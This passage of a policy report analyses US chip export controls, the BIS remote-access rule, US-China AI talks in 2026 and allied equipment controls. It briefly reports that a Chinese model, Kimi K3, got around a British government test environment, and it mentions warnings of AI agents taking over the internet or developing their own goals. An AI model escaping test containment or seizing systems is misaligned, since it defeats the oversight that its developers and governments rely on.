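The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. A site of that size is far too small to train a leading model in a useful time, so the rule restricts much more than frontier training. As chips improve, the rule will also cover sites with fewer chips. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the average Nvidia chip's performance in 2026, fewer than 200 new chips would reach the threshold, and they would fit in three racks.

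BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing its chips among several sites that work as one pool. But ten unconnected data centres could each rent 700 H100s to Chinese companies, 7,000 in total, and none would need a licence on this ground. This arrangement would suit running models better than training them.

The rule depends heavily on suppliers knowing who uses the chips. Suppliers must obtain records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether Chinese owners indirectly control any of them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the restricted use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The firm adds that the restriction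 also covers a customer from an unrestricted country if it is training a model for a Chinese company.

These duties continue after delivery. If a data centre later begins renting chips to Chinese companies above the threshold, it needs permission for the change. Chinese companies may still rent chips used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show a user, if someone files a report with BIS. The same chips could do other work, and customer records would not reveal it because they show who is paying, not what the chips are computing.

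The rule also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report shipments monthly. The law firm Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exemption for approved companies. Other law firms count only five new countries, perhaps because sending these chips to most of the Middle East already required a licence.

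Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that do not will "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. BIS cannot easily remove chips already in a data centre in Malaysia, but it can withhold future shipments.

Operators may trust BIS less after this rule. The agency now says its 2023 controls always covered some rented compute, for instance where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's capacity. On this reading, if a Chinese company has been renting 6,000 of a site's 10,000 H100s, whoever supplied the chips for that purpose may already have broken the law, and BIS advises violators to report themselves. If the company rented 4,000, the operator would need a licence only under the new rule. A company that had relied on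 the agency's earlier advice may now conclude that complying did not protect it. That would raise its estimate of *r*, the probability of punishment despite compliance in the condition for holding back.

### Whether the controls deter or only deny

A government that uses chip controls to persuade a rival, rather than only to keep chips away from it, has to explain how the rival could regain access. The Bureau of Industry and Security has said the 2022 and 2023 controls are meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the remote-access rule by saying that the most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). In these statements, neither the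 bureau nor Moolenaar named a cap, an inspection or a limit on military AI that China could accept in return for relief from the controls.

The chip controls are a form of denial. China faces the same restriction whether it expands its data centres or holds back, so *q* and *r* are nearly equal in the condition B < (q − r) × C, and even a very large *C* gives it little reason to stop. The controls can still lower what China expects to gain from expanding, but only to the extent that they keep chips and equipment out.

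The circumstances in which Washington eased its restrictions point the same way.

| Restriction | Eased | What accompanied the change |
|---|---|---|
| H20 licence requirement, April 2025 | July 2025 | Trade talks over rare earth magnets, then a 15% share of revenue |
| Affiliates rule, September 2025 | November 2025 | China's suspension of its October rare earth controls |
| Presumption of refusal for the H200 | January 2026 | A 25% fee and conditions on supply, buyers and testing |

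None of these changes followed a Chinese decision to build fewer data centres or train smaller models, and Washington has never offered to ease controls in exchange for one. China obtained relief from the affiliates rule by threatening American industry and then agreeing to withdraw the threat. This history gives Chinese officials good evidence that pressure over rare earths works, but no evidence about whether restraint in compute would.

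A defender of the controls could reply that they were meant to preserve a lead, not to offer China a deal. If the United States stated conditions for lifting them, China could meet those conditions and then catch up. This position is consistent, but it is hard to reconcile with selling H200s for a fee. It also means the controls cannot be evidence that deterrence works.

The closest thing to a deterrent threat in the record targets third countries. Commerce plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or by blacklisting companies, according to The Vanguard USA. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can also add countries to the five. When BIS reviews licences for those countries, it will consider how well each one controls exports and cooperates on enforcement. A government in Southeast Asia can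 therefore see what would bring more restrictions and what might bring fewer, but China has no such guide.

### Four bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed laws that would make parts of the controls harder to reverse.

- The Remote Access Security Act would extend export law explicitly to rented compute. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.
- The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026.
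- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location.
- The MATCH Act would press allied countries to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment.

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of the four bills not enacted by then will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

The Remote Access Security Act was still a proposal when BIS issued its own rule. WilmerHale points out that the agency had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access. A company challenging the rule in court could cite that support to argue that BIS lacked the authority to issue it. A judge might then end the restriction at a time that suited neither government, without any concession from China.

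The AI Overwatch Act would affect American promises more than American threats. If Congress could block chip sales, a president could not be sure of delivering licences offered to China in exchange for a limit on compute, just as the Reagan administration could not control sanctions on South Africa. A bargain that Congress approved in advance would be more believable, but slower and harder to reach.

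### What the controls have done to China's compute

A rough calculation suggests that China would have much more compute without the controls. Before the controls tightened in 2023, Chinese customers provided a fifth to a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If they had bought a fifth of Nvidia's output in 2026, they would have received about 4.6 million H100e, probably more than twice China's entire stock. This assumes that Beijing would have let companies buy freely and that they could have paid for that much, both of which are doubtful.

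Smugglers have made up part of the shortfall and, by Epoch AI's median estimate, supplied about a third of China's stock. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 a chip, this would be about 5,300 chips, or less than 1% of the estimated smuggled total. It would take more than 100 networks of that size to smuggle the estimated total, though one case is little evidence about enforcement as a whole.

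Legalising H200 sales reduced the incentive to smuggle that chip, since a buyer with a licence doesn't need a smuggler. Newer Nvidia chips remain banned, so smugglers can still profit from those.

Estimates of China's share of the world's compute usually count chips by location, so they overstate the Chinese shortage by leaving out compute that Chinese developers rent abroad. A cluster in Johor that serves a Chinese developer, for example, counts as Malaysian. No reliable public total exists for such arrangements. If BIS enforces the remote-access rule strictly after February 2027, Chinese developers could lose much of this capacity without any change in the figures for China itself. The loss could be slow, because the chips are already installed and the main penalty falls on future deliveries.

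China's domestic chips still make up for only a small part of the lost supply, partly because controls on memory and chipmaking equipment make it hard for Huawei to raise output. Chinese developers have also adapted by getting more from the chips they have, as DeepSeek did with its H800s, but more efficient methods also help developers with plenty of compute.

### Preserving a lead or speeding self-reliance

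Supporters of the controls argue that a lead in compute is most valuable if AI systems soon do much of the research on their successors. In that case, delaying China by a few years could matter more than how strong its chip industry is in the 2030s.

Critics argue that every restriction gives Chinese companies another reason not to depend on American suppliers. When Nvidia cannot sell, Huawei gains customers, revenue and engineers who learn to write software for its chips. Orders for the H20 and H200 were low after Washington allowed them again, and in late 2025 China reportedly told state-funded data centres to use domestic AI chips. Both are consistent with the critics' argument.

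China set up its national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and announced its "Made in China 2025" plan for industrial self-reliance a year later, well before the controls, so Beijing would probably have promoted domestic chips without them. The controls plausibly made private companies more willing to go along, since many had preferred Nvidia's products for as long as they could get them.

The two sides are also partly talking about different controls. A ban on finished chips increases demand for Chinese ones, while limits on equipment and memory restrict how many Chinese factories can make. A government could therefore allow H200 sales to take customers from Huawei while keeping the equipment controls. But Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand, so imported H200s mostly add to China's compute instead of replacing Huawei's chips. The plan would make more sense if Huawei made enough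 chips to need the customers Nvidia could take.

The US government has also tried to reduce demand for Huawei's chips more directly. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Chinese-designed advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, "risks violating" American export law, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports. The warning may deter multinational companies that need American suppliers, but it is unlikely to deter Chinese developers that BIS has already cut off.

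The evidence suggests that the controls will preserve a lead for the next few years, since the gap in chip output is wide and Huawei cannot close it without better memory and equipment. After that, the outcome depends on whether Chinese firms learn to make that equipment, which Epoch AI doubts will happen before 2030. If they succeed, lifting the controls would offer China little that it could not make itself. So if Washington ever decides to ask for limits on compute in return for relaxing the controls, it could probably obtain more now than in the 2030s.

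## How Washington and Beijing read each other's signals

If Washington offered to relax its chip controls in return for limits on compute, Chinese officials would judge the offer by what the United States had already said and done. American officials judge Chinese offers the same way. The two presidents met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time, so there is now a fair amount of evidence about how each government understands the other.

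### Why rivals discount reassurance

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders fit new information into the image they already hold of a rival. If they think the rival is hostile, they interpret its concessions as weakness or trickery. When the Soviet Union announced in 1956 that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, suggested that the men might go to work on atomic bombs instead.

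Governments also overestimate how clear their own signals are. In Jervis's account, a government that means no harm assumes that others can tell. If a rival objects to a measure meant as defensive, the government may take the objection as a sign of bad intentions. Jervis added that leaders tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and coordinated than it is, so they mistake accidents or quarrels between departments for parts of a plan.

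A rival may also have good reasons to discount a signal. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 20% chance that Washington wants a fair bargain, and Washington then offers talks. The official believes that a fair-minded American government would make the offer 90% of the time, and that one bent on holding China back would make it 60% of the time, because talks cost little. The chance that Washington wants a fair bargain is now

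(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27.

The offer has raised the official's trust by only seven percentage points. American officials might find it hard to imagine a hostile government making such an offer and put the chance at 10% instead of 60%. They would then expect trust to rise to 69% and would see a cool reply as bad faith. Which side is mistaken depends on how often a hostile government would offer talks, which nobody can observe directly.

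### From Geneva to Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television feature, reports only that the two sides discussed AI's risks and global governance. The Los Angeles Times, citing four people who attended, reports that the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegation dismissed their worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls.

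Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American initiative to restrict a capability "as being a trap". He thought they also found the risk abstract, because China was focused on using AI rather than building the most powerful systems.

Washington had tightened its chip controls seven months before the safety talks in Geneva, and Sullivan had argued in 2022 for keeping as large a lead as possible in certain key technologies. The Americans saw the controls and the talks as separate policies, but a Chinese official could reasonably see both as attempts to limit what China could do with AI.

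In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI*, a 2026 commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, says this took a year of grinding diplomacy. The pledge covers only the decision to use the weapons, so a government could keep it while using AI to sort early-warning data. The Los Angeles Times describes it more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control.

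Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found signs that the United States and China were both integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

The official dialogue then lapsed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without one. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks but found it uninterested.

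### What the 2026 summits produced

Interest returned in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that the presidents agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ranked the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements.

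Xi visited Washington in September, and the two met again in Shenzhen on 19 November during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The table compares what each government announced.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks to follow on "AI protocols" | A "constructive exchange" and an intergovernmental AI dialogue |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, a channel for incidents, and agreement to call AI "super intelligence" | An AI dialogue on risks and benefits, a channel for incidents, and respect for the American wording |
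| Shenzhen, November | Humans always involved in military decisions, and no autonomous AI for major military actions | Closer coordination against AI's safety risks, and AI always under human control |

None of these accounts mentions a limit on chips, data centres or training. Lee (2026) writes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that at the September summit neither side agreed to slow anything down. By late November, neither government had announced any limit on compute.

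The naming of the September dialogue shows how a sender can overestimate agreement. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry replied that it attached importance to the American position and respected the wording. But the ministry continued to write "artificial intelligence". "Super intelligence" could cause confusion because the White House now uses it for all AI, however limited.

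The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is less certain than the nuclear pledge. It comes from Bessent's interview with CNBC. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) reports his words alongside a quotation from Xi, published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, about human control of AI in general. The next day Trump announced that the two sides had agreed on "joint guardrails". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

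Even with a joint text, Washington and Beijing could disagree about what its terms mean. The Straits Times reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants both countries to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they cannot use the same phrase for different degrees of machine autonomy. For example, both governments could say that a human was involved, whether a commander approved every strike an AI system suggested or approved its rules once and let it act on them for a month.

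The incident channel is the most practical result, but its details are unsettled. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents would justify using it. Accounts also differ on whether it exists yet. In October, CCTV News quoted Kevin Rudd, whom it identified as the Asia Society's global president, as saying he understood it was already running. But Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in November Bessent described the two countries as setting it up and expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

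In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could be one trigger for using the channel. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents. The channel would then help only if the government receiving a report believed it, including any claim that the incident was an accident. A record of prompt and accurate reports about small incidents would make a report about a large one easier to believe.

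### A slowdown that keeps the chip controls

On 12 September 2026, twelve days before the Washington summit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to pace the development of frontier AI. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He also wrote that pacing it worldwide would require China's cooperation, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

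In the same essay, Amodei described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger and asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted the government to act against smuggling and against Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad.

On a reassuring reading, Amodei, the head of a leading American company, was offering to give up some of its progress for everyone's safety. The controls would protect the United States if China refused to join, which he called the "toughest dilemma" in his plan. On a hostile reading, Americans would slow down at a pace they chose while China remained under restrictions it had never accepted.

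Simple arithmetic supports both the American reading, that the controls make a slowdown safe, and the Chinese reading, that they would freeze the gap between the two countries. Suppose that the United States has six times as much compute as China and that both stocks normally grow 2.5-fold a year. If American companies slowed to 1.5-fold growth and China did not, the American lead would shrink from six times to about 2.2 times in two years. If the controls also held China to 1.5-fold growth, the lead would stay at six times. These figures are only an illustration, because Amodei's proposal concerns the abilities of models rather than compute.

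Chinese state media immediately interpreted the essay as hostile. A Global Times editorial called it a "Cold War playbook" meant to curb China's AI and preserve American hegemony, as The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* reports. China Daily called the support for Amodei from Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman a "coordinated play". It compared the proposal to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global governance of AI.

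The charge of coordination fits Jervis's observation about imagined plans. Two days after the essay appeared, Trump denounced efforts to slow AI as a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, so he was not part of any such coordination. However, an editorial is also a signal to readers at home and in developing countries whose support China wants, so it may not show what Chinese officials privately believe.

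The objection about the guest list is harder to dismiss. Under the condition for holding back, a promise to stop has little effect if the penalty comes regardless, and Amodei's demands on chips did not depend on China refusing to slow down. A different version, such as one that exchanged chip licences for an inspected slowdown in both countries, would have been harder for Chinese officials to call containment, but also much harder to win support for in Washington.

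### China's position on slowing down

Chinese officials now treat the danger of losing control of AI more seriously in public than they did at Geneva. China's internet regulator had included this scenario in its AI safety framework by September 2024, and a year later it expanded the framework to describe a sudden leap in an AI system's intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

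But the *Qiushi* article did not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion. Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) describes the same combination of alarm and refusal to slow down in September. Foreign Minister Wang Yi has said that China wants to fit good brakes before setting off, which promises caution but not slower development. Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* observes that, despite its concerns, China plans to advance on every front through a national programme to spread AI across the economy and government.

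China's security officials also worry about different AI risks than Americans do. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI cybersecurity model as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, and he listed threats to the political system among AI's dangers. When Beijing calls for "AI safety", Americans may think it means keeping AI from escaping human control, but Chen was at least as concerned about AI that the United States controls.

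Analysts close to the government have gone further than its officials. Soon after the September summit, Liu Chong proposed in an article that the two countries build a shared vocabulary for AI risk. Liu directs a research centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to Chen's ministry. *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, by the Korean journalist 최, summarises Liu's article from an account in the South China Morning Post.

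Liu thinks AI changes too fast for governments to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous systems. He would replace abstract red lines with a system that raises or lowers the level of response as the risk changes. Three questions would need common answers:

- How much independent action by an AI system is dangerous?
- Which kinds of behaviour count as a security incident?
- When should a developer slow or stop training because the risk has grown?

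He adds that neither country would have to share its core technology or model weights, and that the arrangement should survive even if competition intensifies.

Hypothetically, graded responses could work as follows. If an AI agent left its test environment but reached no outside network, its developer's government would notify the other government in writing within three days. If the agent broke into a foreign network, the two governments would speak immediately. If the same model broke into a foreign network again, the developer would stop training it until both governments had examined the cause.

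Liu's approach avoids a weakness that MIRI found in MAIM, which depends on a single threshold that nobody can define or observe. Governments could also begin with mild responses and correct mistakes. But each government would grade its own companies' incidents and would be tempted to grade them low, so the higher levels would need outside evidence. Because the scheme responds to what models do, either country could also keep adding chips as long as no incident occurred.

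His third question still matters because it treats slowing or stopping training as something the two countries could discuss. Li Yan, who directs CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, raises a similar idea in *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓* (2026), an article for the Hong Kong outlet HK01. Li describes a prisoner's dilemma in which calls to slow down grow louder while development speeds up, because neither side will pause alone. Li then asks whether the two countries can find a way to control the pace together.

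Unlike Liu, Li wants red lines around high-risk behaviour, so even colleagues at the same institute disagree about the method. Neither article commits the Chinese government to anything, but they suggest that Beijing's refusal applies most firmly to a slowdown on American terms.

### American spending and speeches, seen from China

Some Chinese scholars see a bubble in the vast data-centre investment that Americans often assume shows determination. In *China's AI Strategy*, an essay that appeared in translation in October 2025, the political economist Di likens American companies' pursuit of superintelligence to a quest for divine enlightenment. He compares the boom to the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s and contrasts it with China's focus on specialised systems that bring practical returns.

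A government that shared Di's view would have little reason to give up anything for a limit on American compute, since it would expect the market to impose one soon. But Di is one scholar, and American investment has continued to rise since he wrote.

Others connect the spending with a long effort to contain China. In its introduction to an interview with Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) traces this effort from Trump's first-term restrictions on Huawei to the present. On this view, Biden's and Trump's policies are stages of one plan. That may exaggerate American consistency, since Washington has banned and approved the same chips within months. But a Chinese company that has lost its suppliers under both presidents has good reason to prepare for further restrictions.

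Some Chinese engineers also distrust American companies' promises to pause. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own skills within a year. He continues his work because other companies would go ahead without him, and he especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Someone who thinks this way would welcome a pause by Anthropic only if it did not leave Anthropic ahead when it ended.

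Trump's statements against slowing AI down probably both reassure and worry Beijing. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added that China agreed, as Lee reports. Chinese officials could conclude that he would not use safety as a pretext for demanding limits on China. He had also said that "whoever wins AI wins", which gives China a reason to speed up. In Shenzhen he told other leaders that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The next day he promised "joint guardrails" with China.

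Trump may have meant guardrails that prevent accidents without slowing anyone down, which would make the two statements consistent. Even so, a Chinese official would have learned very little from them about whether Washington would ever accept a cap on compute. Trump also told Xi that their countries would never have a problem as long as he and Xi were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The remark was friendly but gave Xi no assurance about the next president.

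### Chinese offers, seen from the United States

Some Americans take Chinese offers of cooperation at face value. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements since 2017 as evidence that China wants to coordinate. In one, from July 2026, Xi called for constantly refined measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI wants a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence, so it has a reason to emphasise encouraging statements. Most of these statements are also easy to make, and a government that wanted only to slow the leading American AI developers might make them too.

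Former officials who have negotiated with China are more suspicious. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, told the Los Angeles Times that he doubted China's claims that it isn't interested in human-level AI. He thinks China is behind because it lacks compute, not because it has chosen another path. The newspaper also describes a worry in Washington that Beijing will claim to be weak to win concessions, as many Americans think it did when it joined the World Trade Organization.

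American suspicion of China's AI plans can become impossible to disprove. Sheehan described how people in the American AI industry, convinced that human-level AI will change everything, cannot believe that China is not pursuing it too. They wonder whether its focus on applications conceals a secret programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". By this reasoning, China was feigning indifference to the risk at Geneva, and is voicing concern in 2026 only to restrain the United States. Remler's case does not depend on China hiding anything. He pointed out that leaders of China's top laboratories had openly complained of too little compute, and jacquesthibs reports that one of those laboratories, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

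Many Americans who favour talks do so for reasons that would not reassure Beijing. In July, former officials argued that the dialogue would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument may be a sensible way to persuade sceptics at home, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them a reason to reveal less.

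The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss slowing down together. Dodge and Hochberg reject such limits altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

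Americans could learn more from rules that burden Chinese developers than from further speeches. If Beijing fears a loss of control, it should be willing to delay a leading Chinese model that fails a safety test. The issue is already real, because in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. China already relies on security assessments and outside testing, according to CNA, but it has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies, as Anthropic has.

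### A chip rule three days before a summit

The remote-access rule became public on 16 November and took effect on the 19th, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Washington had offered cooperation and imposed a new restriction in the same week, which could have several explanations.

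| Possible reading | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington wanted to put pressure on Xi before the meeting | The timing | It named nothing that China could do to have the rule lifted |
| Washington treats chips and AI safety as separate matters | Bessent discussed the safety understanding and confirmed the chip restrictions in the same interview | None in the American record, though China does not accept the separation |
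| The White House wanted to reassure critics of its talks with China | A similar bill had passed the House by a wide margin | No official has given this reason |
| The timing was an accident of bureaucracy | The gap in the rules had been known for years | The announcement credited the Treasury and the National Security Council |

The evidence best fits separation. Bessent heads the Treasury, which helped write the rule, and he also speaks for the AI dialogue, so a Chinese official could hardly blame the rule on people who didn't know about the talks. Liu Chong also wants risk management to continue however fierce the competition becomes, which is a kind of separation. But while he proposed continuing the talks despite American restrictions, he did not say that China should accept those restrictions.

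On 12 November, before the rule appeared, a China Daily editorial argued that the United States was contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting technology exports to China. This gave Chinese commentators one explanation for the rule, and Amodei's essay gave them another. In September he had asked for both a slowdown and a crackdown on remote access, and by mid-November Washington had rejected the slowdown and imposed the crackdown. The House had passed its bill on remote access eight months before the essay, so this sequence is weak evidence that the restrictions were always the real purpose. However, a reader who already expected containment could see it as confirmation and would have little reason to check the dates.

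The rule changed nothing for such a reader. It did more damage to officials in Beijing who had argued that cooperation on safety would lead to relief from chip restrictions, because they now had to explain why a new restriction had arrived while the two governments were preparing to talk.

Beijing still went ahead with the meeting, and its tone was warm. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Global Times that the two sides had to manage their differences over the rule and that the United States should take concrete steps. China seems to have treated the rule as one more dispute within a relationship it wants to keep stable. This is some evidence that the two governments can talk about accidents while they fight over chips, but it doesn't show that they could agree on compute, because those talks would be about the chips themselves.

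Once the February deadline passes, Chinese officials will be able to judge the rule by how many licences Washington has granted to data centres that already serve Chinese companies. Approving most applications would suggest that Washington mainly wanted to know who was using the chips, while refusing them all would support the view that it wanted to take the chips away.

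## How allies and third countries read the signals

The United States only partly controls China's access to compute. The leading makers of lithography machines, AI chips and memory are in other countries, as are many of the chips that Chinese companies rent. The governments of those countries watch American moves towards China to judge what those moves mean for them. If these governments stop cooperating, American threats to cut off supplies and promises to restore them both become weaker.

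### Abandonment and entrapment

An ally may fear that a stronger partner will abandon it, by withholding support or trading away its interests, or entrap it, by dragging it into a conflict it does not want. The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1984 that reducing one risk tends to increase the other. Closer ties to the partner, for example, make abandonment less likely but entrapment more likely.

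Allies may fear both a loosening and a tightening of US compute controls. Suppose an ally has stopped its companies from selling to China at Washington's request. If Washington then relaxes its own rules in a deal with Beijing, the ally has lost sales for a policy the United States no longer follows. If Washington tightens its rules instead, China may retaliate against the ally, which is often easier to hurt than the United States.

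### The Netherlands and the MATCH Act

The Dutch company ASML has not shipped its most advanced lithography machines to China. The current dispute is over older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which Chinese factories use to make fairly advanced chips. The Dutch government restricted some of these in 2023. In September 2024 it extended its licensing requirement to two more models that the United States had already restricted on its own, according to Asia Financial's *China Slates US After Dutch Bow to ASML Chip Curbs Pressure*. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of coercing its allies.

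The United States bars its toolmakers from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese factories, but the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies do so, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Servicing may now matter more than new sales. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that two Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. Without ASML's maintenance, however, Chinese factories would produce fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months.

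The MATCH Act is meant to close this gap. In early December, congressional leaders cleared it for inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. That bill has passed every year for half a century. The House committee's version of the act, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), sets out the following procedure:

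1. Within 90 days, American agencies identify the critical equipment and the Chinese factories to restrict.
2. Meanwhile, they ask allied suppliers to adopt equivalent controls, including licences for servicing.
3. After 240 days, or 300 with a one-time extension, they list the allies that have not done so.
4. The Commerce Department then applies American controls to those allies' equipment, claiming authority even over machines with only a trace of controlled American content.

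If Congress enacted the House timetable at the end of December, the Netherlands would have until late August 2027, or late October with the extension. The final text may differ, and the Senate's version gave allies only 150 days before any extension.

The act lists what allies must do to obtain relief, while the chip controls give China no such list. But the act's assurance is weaker than its threat. If an ally complies after Washington has imposed controls, American agencies "may" lift them, but if the agencies later conclude that the ally has weakened its own rules, they "shall" reimpose the controls within 60 days of that conclusion.

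Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament in November that the bill goes "much, much too far" and that the Netherlands will not let others dictate to it. He also said it "doesn't add up" that Washington was demanding new restrictions from allies while sending very advanced AI chips to China, according to Metro's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026). His government plans to ask Washington not to enforce the law if it passes and is considering countermeasures with the European Union.

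The complaint about a double standard is now weaker. The same defence package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and Nvidia says it has stopped selling H200s there. Legislators have also softened the servicing ban, so ASML could still maintain restricted machines with American permission. This may protect some of ASML's revenue, but it would also give the US government a decision that the Dutch government insists on making itself.

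Supporters of the bill have a reasonable case too, because American controls restrict China less if Dutch engineers can still repair machines that Americans are barred from servicing. ASML also has a commercial reason to resist the bill, since it expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

In April, China's commerce ministry threatened "necessary measures" if the act passed, but Sjoerdsma did not get the impression from Chinese ministers that they would retaliate against the Netherlands. The threat and the apparent restraint both make sense if China wants the Dutch to blame Washington. Global Times' *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* quotes Chinese scholars who present the US-Dutch dispute as proof that the United States sacrifices its allies.

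### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan's Tokyo Electron and Nikon make advanced chipmaking equipment, and Japanese companies are leading suppliers of some chipmaking chemicals. Since July 2023, Japan has required licences to export 23 kinds of equipment. Under the MATCH Act, the United States would ask Japan to tighten its controls, particularly on servicing.

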